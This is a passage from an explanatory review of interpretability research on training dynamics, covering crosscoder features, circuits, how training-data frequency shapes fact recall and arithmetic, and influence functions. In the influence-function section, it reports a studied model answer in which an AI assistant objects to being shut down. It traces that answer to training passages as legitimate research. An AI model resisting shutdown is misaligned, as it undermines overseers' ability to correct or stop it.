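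One OLMoE head lost its induction pattern too, but removing it still cut accuracy by 3.1 points at the final checkpoint, where accuracy was only about 4% to 5% with the head in place. This head had begun to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, a step the copying procedure also uses. A head can therefore fail the usual test for induction and still contribute to induction. Each of the three models comes from a single training run, so another run might replace different heads or fewer of them.

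### Following features with a crosscoder

Heads and neurons have fixed positions in a network, so researchers can find the same ones in every checkpoint. Features are directions that can rotate during training, and a crosscoder is one way to keep track of them. In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, it describes the activity h at checkpoint t as

$$h^{(t)} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i^{(t)}$$

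For a given token, feature i has a single strength αᵢ, which the crosscoder computes from all the checkpoints together. Training penalises αᵢ multiplied by the length of φᵢ, so the length shrinks to nearly zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help reconstruct the activity. For a feature for French text, φᵢ might have a length of 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 20,000, which would suggest that the model developed the feature gradually.

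In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To check that the length of a feature's direction was a good measure of how strongly the model represented the feature, they trained separate probes at each checkpoint to detect when the feature was active. Probes had smaller errors for features with longer directions, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

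Some features were already there in the untrained network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, features turned sharply, almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They rotated more slowly afterward. Once formed, most features lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues call training before this turning point a statistical phase. The loss fell quickly towards the lowest value possible for a predictor that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. This matches the early behaviour in Michaelov's experiments. In the second phase, feature learning, the model added features in superposition.

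As evidence for that second phase, they estimated how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert\varphi_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat\varphi_i\cdot\varphi_j)^2}$$

where φ̂ᵢ is φᵢ scaled to length 1. For three features of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds of a dimension, and together they fill both dimensions. In the smaller Pythia model, the total fell around the turning point and then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues read this as the model compressing its initial features to make room for new ones.

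More complex features tended to form later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 across 100 features), and the complexity ratings came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.

### Linking features to test scores

A feature may form just as a score improves without contributing to the improvement. Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to three tasks, including subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They then removed either the highest-ranked features or all the others. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt most of the performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to preserve most of it.

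The features for agreement also appeared in sequence, first those for plural nouns and then those that recognised phrases such as "near the desk" or marked where they ended. Three of these later features each made the largest contribution at different times. Like the attention heads, they could replace one another while the model continued to perform the task.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such contributions separately at each checkpoint. Their score for a sentence is the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the correct one. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is how much the score rises when the feature's activity is set to zero, so a positive effect means that the feature was helping. To compare checkpoints, they calculate

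$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

If a feature has effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its relative effects are 10%, 30% and 60%. Because the measure uses absolute values, it shows when a feature mattered most but not whether it helped or hurt.

In Pythia 1B, features that mattered for agreement after 1 billion tokens often responded to single words or fragments, such as "woman" or the "-ans" in "vans". After 4 billion tokens, one important feature responded to plural nouns for people, including "students" and "bloggers". By 286 billion tokens, the model had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy had already levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so these later features formed with little visible gain on the test.

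Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift in OLMo 1B. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared across several languages replaced some that were specific to one. The sharing was weaker for Hindi and Arabic, and much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation.

These results depend on how people labeled the features. The effects are also estimated from gradients, not measured by removing each feature in turn. The evidence is stronger for the broad shift from words to grammatical classes than for the history of any one feature.

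The choice of checkpoints can also change how a feature appears to develop. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), many features peaked early and faded when a crosscoder was trained on the output parameters of Pythia 1B. Training it only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards removed this pattern, and 91% of the features peaked at the first checkpoint and never fell below half that peak. Ge's fading features came from internal activity rather than output parameters, but their crosscoder also included the untrained network.

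### Changes that happen together

Several of the changes in Pythia fall close together. The table converts between steps and tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Change | Source | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between subject and verb | Yao and colleagues | 512 to 2,000 | 1.1 to 4.2 billion |
| Most new features begin to form | Ge and colleagues | about 1,000 | about 2.1 billion |
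| Induction heads | Tigges and colleagues | soon after 950 | soon after 2 billion |
| Heads that copy names | Tigges and colleagues | 950 to 3,800 | 2 to 8 billion |
| Induction features | Ge and colleagues | mostly 10,000 to 100,000 | mostly 21 to 210 billion |

The first four changes overlap so much that researchers cannot tell from timing alone which of them depend on one another. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so their order within that gap is unknown. Researchers can also date such changes with the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters, but merely tracking it over training does not show which changes depend on one another either.

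Induction features formed much later than induction heads, even though both concern the same copying pattern. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the right place in random text. Under Ge's rule, a feature counts as an induction feature if, in the real passages that activate it most strongly, it responds to the second occurrence of a pair of words but not the first. When a model "learned induction" therefore depends on whether a researcher measures heads or features.

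### Explanations of untrained networks

An interpretability method may find a plausible structure in a model even if training did not create it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

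The equivalent test for language models is to analyse a network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film reviews through an untrained version of BERT, an older language model. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Different words produce different activity even in a random network, so the probe can learn which activity goes with favourable words. Other researchers have obtained apparently meaningful features and circuits from random networks.

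The paper recommends comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network or a partly trained checkpoint. Pythia makes this easy because its first checkpoint is the untrained network. Ge and colleagues included that checkpoint, so they could distinguish features that existed before training from those that formed during it. Yao's group had a good behavioural comparison because the models failed the agreement task at step 512. The group also had ten training runs, which showed how much the results varied.

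Xu ran the most direct controls for attention heads, removing random heads from the same layers and measuring how strongly Pythia's heads attended to randomly chosen positions. In 99% of cases the score was below about 2.1, while a head needed a score of 50 to count as an induction head. Bayazit and colleagues repeated their crosscoder training with three random seeds, which tests the method's stability, but they did not include an untrained model among their checkpoints.

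### Different circuits for the same computation

Even when a circuit is real, finding a different one at a later checkpoint does not prove that the model computes the answer differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five fully trained Pythia models, using a copying task in which the model had to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, with a mixed set for comparison, and ran the search three times for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

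The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections, but these differences are weak evidence that the models handled the two differently. Connections found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also returned different circuits.

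To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer when given another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search found the difference. An inability to tell circuits apart therefore does not explain the result for Pythia. The method could still miss small differences in accuracy, or differences between features inside a single component.

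This problem affects some findings about training more than others. Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably between checkpoints, but some of that could come from the search choosing different, equally good connections. The evidence that heads change roles is stronger, because Xu tested the same heads at both ends of training. In Pythia, removing them mattered at first but not later. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs find, then testing each circuit under the other conditions. For checkpoints, that would mean testing an early circuit in the later model before concluding that the model has replaced it.

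## Success and failure on rare facts and on arithmetic

Researchers need the training data as well as checkpoints to connect a change inside a model to particular text. If the data is public, they can count how often a name, number or fact occurs in it, then test whether that count is related to what they find inside the model when the same item appears in the input. Early work compared the counts only with the model's answers.

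### Common numbers and common facts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three open models on simple arithmetic. The largest was GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. The questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?", and the researchers counted how often the first number appeared anywhere in the Pile. GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher when that number was 24 than when it was the rarer 23.

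With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 points higher on problems with the most common tenth of first numbers than on those with the rarest tenth, though even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. For addition, its accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

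These counts don't establish the cause, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply, and most mentions of 24 are unrelated to multiplication.

Researchers can measure a fact's frequency more directly by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this count with OLMo 7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages over the course of training. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the share of facts that the model recalled had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of their frequency. The correlation was weak up to 41 billion tokens and strong by 125 billion. This delay would fit the plateau in Zucchet's experiments, where models developed a way to recall facts before learning about individual people.

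The figure of 0.93 is for groups of facts, and single facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cut-off that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have been nearly as accurate.

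In the other languages, OLMo also recalled many facts below the cut-off, including 190 in Greek. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English. When the model got a rare fact right, its internal activity was more similar to its activity on the English version of the question than when it got one wrong. Many of the recalled facts concerned relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so some may have been lucky guesses.

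### Facts as linear maps

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the counts with something inside the model. They used a linear relational embedding, which is a matrix W and a vector b that together approximate everything a model does between reading a subject and predicting the object. In the prompt "The capital of France is", let s be the activity at "France" in a middle layer, and o the final activity from which the model predicts "Paris". The approximation is

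$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The relation is linear if the same W and b also map "Japan" to "Tokyo" and other countries to their capitals. This isn't guaranteed, because many nonlinear steps lie between s and o.

In an invented example with only two dimensions, let France be (1, 2), Japan (3, 1), and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then France maps to (2, 4) and Japan to (6, 5). If the model predicts "Paris" from activity near (2, 4) and "Tokyo" from activity near (6, 5), this one map gives the correct capital for both countries. Merullo and colleagues estimated W for a real model by measuring how small changes in s alter o and averaging over eight examples of the relation.

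A map can fit well without describing what the model uses, so the researchers also ran the map backwards. To turn Paris into Tokyo, o has to change by (4, 1). The inverse of W converts this into a change of (2, −1) in s, which moves France to (3, 1), the position of Japan. In the real test, they made this kind of edit to the model's representation of the subject and let the model continue. The causality score is the share of edits after which the model gave the new answer.

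Merullo and colleagues did this for 24 relations, including countries and their largest cities, companies and their chief executives, and stars and their constellations. They studied GPT-J and eight checkpoints of each of two OLMo models. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and other terms, and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. The causality score correlated most strongly with this count (0.82), and less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

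Relations were nearly linear, with causality scores averaging above 0.9, when their average co-occurrence count exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. These thresholds were about the same at early and late checkpoints, so a very common relation could be linear after only 41 billion tokens. The smallest model needed the most examples, as in Huang's experiments, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds are averages over whole relations and do not mean that a model needs to see a fact 1,000 times to recall it.

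A model can also get a relation's facts right without representing the relation linearly. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. At one point in training, national foods had a higher causality score (65%) than accuracy (42%). For most relations, the two measures ended up close together.

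All of this evidence is correlational, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not afford to pretrain new models with altered counts. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, capitals may be easier to learn than constellations because they are stated plainly in more kinds of text. Huang's team controlled frequency, but only for invented tasks, and did not measure linear relational embeddings.

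### Estimating the counts from the model

If common facts leave a recognisable trace in a language model, researchers should be able to estimate how common they were without seeing the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the frequency of an object, such as "The Beatles", from how well the linear map worked and how confident the language model was. On relations the random forest had not seen, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count.

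The method partly carried over to another language model. With a predictor trained on OLMo, 65% of the estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average. With a predictor trained on GPT-J, the corresponding figures for OLMo were 49%, 41% and 41%. Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were little better than guessing the average.

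The predictor estimated 2,986,989 mentions of "Australia" in GPT-J's training data, close to the true 3,582,602, but other estimates were far off. The data mentioned Princess Diana 27,094 times, while the predictor estimated 5,826 mentions when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method may give a rough idea of what kinds of text a closed dataset contains, but it can't show whether a particular fact was in it.

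### Recognised names and invented answers

A model that lacks a fact can say so or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that affect this choice in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on only one of these groups, and found them for all four kinds of name.

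One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another, for unknown names, responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", which is not a film. This second feature was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

To test whether the features had any effect, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown without intervention, but invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

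These interventions were about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so they may have had effects that the features never have in ordinary use. A second test avoided this problem by altering the model's parameters so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. The model then declined to answer far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing the attention to the name that later heads use to retrieve facts about it.

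*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that response. This works well for Michael Jordan, because the model also has the facts. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to activate these features and suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact in question, so the model makes up an answer.

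A model can also recognize an entity and still be wrong about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the Gemma work beyond English, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Steering with the recognition features still worked on that wrong answer.

This account implies that a model should invent answers most often when a name is frequent in the training corpus but rarely appears with the fact in question. If the name is also rare, the model should be more likely to decline. Ferrando and colleagues could not check this for Gemma because Google has not published the model's training data, and they defined known names by the model's answers instead of by corpus counts. OLMo would be a better model for the test because its training text is public.

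### One sum, several mechanisms

A model can answer 36 + 59 correctly without having seen that sum, so counting copies of it in the corpus explains little. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) propose that models combine many partial rules, each carried out by one or more neurons. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, one neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but can't pick out 158 by itself.

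The table applies three such rules to 36 + 59, with invented scores.

| Candidate | Between 90 and 99 | Ends in 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 85 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 94 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but 95 satisfies all three. If the first rule is not applied, 95, 85 and 105 fit the other two equally well. A wrong answer should therefore usually satisfy some of the rules.

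About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a rule that Nikankin and colleagues could describe. Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more rules on average, but these rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. In Pythia, the same kind of rules formed gradually during training and accounted for most of the arithmetic from the earliest checkpoint with good accuracy onward.

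*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the computation more compactly. It reports that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line that gives its rough size. Together these form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the models rotate around the circles, as Nanda's small network did for modular addition.

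On the circle for tens, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle for hundreds, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position for 95.

In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity for one number with their fitted helix, most of its effect on the answer remained. They could not find the exact step that combines the two numbers' angles on the helix, and the helix fit the sum less well in Llama.

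These two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 can use the circle for tens, and one that favours a range can use the longer circle or the line. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that handles plain sums as well as sums of months, weekdays and hours. This circuit, too, combines several parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone but together give one answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a feature in Claude for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is active on "36+59=" and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. So models seem to share some mechanisms for addition between contexts, a question the controlled experiments could not settle.

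### Off by ten and off by one

Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59. It may have failed to carry the 1, or it may have computed the last digit correctly but been unsure of the tens digit. Researchers can't tell which from a single mistake, so they look at which sums the model gets wrong.

GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the answers that were 10 too low to come from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, as would be expected if the model were failing to carry. They think the error arises later, when the model turns its representation of the sum into an answer. The scores it gives to candidate answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also get high scores when the correct answer is 95. The model also tends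 to give smaller numbers higher scores, which favours 85.

Carrying does matter in some other models. GPT-J represents 36 as one token and produces a two-digit answer in one step, whereas Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, reads and writes numbers digit by digit. It starts from the left, so it has to anticipate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested it on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

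$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the column to the right adds up to 15, so Φ is 1.5 and the carry is 1.

The model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, and an error occurs when the noise pushes it across a whole number, which is very unlikely when Φ is 1.5 but much more likely when it is near 1 or 2. Wen and colleagues estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The chance of a wrong carry is then about 2% when Φ is 0.9, as in 36 + 63, and 42% when it is 0.99, as for the first digit of 366 + 633. These percentages only illustrate the formula, because Wen and colleagues estimated the noise from much longer sums, and it probably depends on the task.

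The measured rate of off-by-one errors did peak near whole numbers, and the fitted curve explained 80% of the variation. Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final activity along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. This changed the digit the model wrote, and cases near a whole number needed a smaller push.

In another test, Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's activity. Using the probes' outputs to correct the model's digits gave 86.7% accuracy. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, but supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the main weakness. The evidence comes mostly from one model, and the researchers did not identify the components that compute the carry.

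*AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes more capable models' errors on long additions partly to carrying and partly to misaligned digits, which result from how the tokenizer splits numbers. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 1234 becomes "123" and "4" while 567 stays whole, so the last digit of the first token stands for tens in 1234 but units in 567. This account predicts that accuracy will rise and fall as the numbers get longer, as it did in the GPT models. An explanation of one model's mistakes can therefore be wrong for a model that splits numbers differently.

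### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Most circuit studies look for the components that produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues located their arithmetic circuit using only problems that the model solved, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also used only solved problems when they replaced activity with the helix. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such circuits also reproduce a model's errors.

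One test used GPT-2 small and the task of predicting the final name in sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary." The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept a published circuit of 26 attention heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They also tested circuits from three automatic search methods. The circuits agreed with the full model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right but only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong, so they usually gave the correct name when the full model did not.

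Errors are often close calls that any small change to the model could reverse. This explained part of the difference in some other tasks, but in this task a difference remained even when Zhang and colleagues compared equally close calls.

They then searched for the missing causes. They restored the outputs of certain heads at certain positions, 63 in all, which raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a new set of prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object that changed hands. When the researchers replaced the information those heads took from the object's position, for example using "snack" instead of "bone", the circuit gave the correct name in 107 of 137 cases. The correct name doesn't depend on the object, so there would be no reason to include the object in an account of how the model solves the task.

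### From a failure back to the training text

Razeghi et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J, but neither connected how often numbers appear in the Pile to the helix. GPT-J makes more mistakes on larger numbers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to its tendency to give smaller answers. Larger numbers also tend to be rarer in text, so a frequency effect would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could compare numbers of similar size but different frequency, such as 23 and 24, and check whether the rarer one has a less accurate position on the helix.

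Even a complete account of the mechanism might not show what training text would have prevented the error. If Qwen's estimate of the carry is too noisy, the remedy could be more long sums, more sums with a carry potential close to a whole number, or a larger model trained on the same text. If a model recognizes a person's name but lacks a fact about them, training on documents that state the fact might supply it. Fine-tuning on examples of declining to answer might instead stop the model from inventing an answer, without teaching it anything about the person. To choose between these remedies, researchers need to estimate which documents affected the answer, or change the training data and train again.

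## Estimating which documents influenced an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. An influence function avoids retraining by using the finished model to estimate how the answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more during training. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

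### The influence function

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise J, the average loss over all the training documents. At a minimum, the gradient of J is zero. Now give document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J plus ε times the loss on z. The minimum moves by a small amount Δθ, to the point where the total gradient is zero again:

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\, g_z \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g_z$$

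Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the average loss curves. In directions where the curvature is strong, a small move away from θ* raises the loss on the other documents a lot, so the parameters move less. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes this adjustment.

To find the effect on an answer, multiply the movement by g_test, the gradient of the loss on that answer, and divide by ε:

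$$\text{influence of } z = -\,g_z^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$$

In an invented model with two parameters, the training gradient is (2, 0), the test gradient is (1, 3), and the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse Hessian has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal, so multiplying it by the training gradient gives (0.5, 0). The dot product with the test gradient is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 0.5, so the influence is −0.5, which means that extra weight on the document lowers the test loss. In a training set of 1,000 documents, adding one more copy corresponds to ε = 1/1,000 and would lower the loss by about 0.0005. Without the Hessian, the influence would be −2, four times too large, because the calculation leaves out how strongly the other documents constrain the first parameter.

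Many studies reverse the sign or measure the probability of the answer instead of its loss. From here on, a positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

### Approximating the inverse

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single minimum. Developers usually stop training before that point, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

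Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with both problems in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. The calculation now estimates a slightly different quantity, the shift in the final parameters if the document counted for more, with a penalty for moving them far or for changing the model's outputs on other training text.

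To make the inverse practical to compute, they used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats layers as independent of each other, which splits one huge matrix into a smaller block for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these vectors as varying independently, so it can approximate the block using one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 1 million and 16 million. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the approximate block. EK-FAC then keeps the main directions from these matrices but measures the curvature along each one again, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

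The method must still compute a gradient for every candidate document. Doing this for a whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million passages in most experiments. They also compressed the gradients of dozens of questions so that they could handle all the questions in one pass through the sample.

In a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the modified target about as well as an older, much slower method, and better than gradients alone. This shows that the approximation is reasonable, but not that the scores predict what would happen if someone retrained the model.

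### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared models of four sizes. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave behind a lonely ship's computer, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

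The larger models also relied less on the language of the text. For Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers translated the shutdown question and answer into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translations. That influence grew considerably with model size.

Word order still mattered, because a passage had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage that mentions the office before George Washington should therefore help, while one that names Washington first should have almost no influence.

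Grosse and colleagues found that influence was concentrated but not confined to a few passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. No single passage they found came close to accounting for a whole answer, which is evidence that the model was not reciting one source. These results are now three years old. They are also limited because a larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote many of the answers, while the researchers measured influence in smaller pretrained models.

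### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Their sample of the pretraining data had 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all.

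Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The researchers chose types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time, and included the written-out steps when they measured influence. They divided each score by the information content of the answer to make long and short answers comparable.

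Every question then had a list of 5 million scores, one per document. If a document that helps with one slope question also helps with another, the two lists should correlate. Lists for questions of the same reasoning type did correlate in three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. The lists for different factual questions mostly did not correlate, so the model seems to draw on largely separate documents for each fact. The lists for different kinds of reasoning did not correlate either, so there was no sign of a general set of documents for mathematics.

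Similar wording could produce the same correlation, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the steps.

They also looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found a full set of answers twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. However, a partial search of the sample found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

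What ranked highly for the slope questions was often the method itself:

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

Documents that gave the procedure for finding a slope, as a formula or as code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which doesn't contain the answer to any particular question. Code was overrepresented among the documents with the most positive influence on reasoning in general, but also among those with the most negative influence.

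The controlled experiments left open whether a model treats varied examples in natural text as one task. The shared documents suggest that these models do so for slope problems. The evidence is incomplete because the sample is a small part of the training data. The models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, and the sampled documents would then all have little influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and the correlations were strong.

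In the larger model, most of the positive influence came from a smaller share of documents for reasoning than for facts. A model that generalises from many sources might be expected to show the opposite. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say noise could also explain the result.

### Pooling documents by topic and format

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wanted to map a whole corpus, but single documents were too unreliable a basis for the map. According to the preprint, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), scores for individual documents can change with the choice of approximation, can be inconsistent from one task to another, and miss interactions, such as two documents that matter only in combination.

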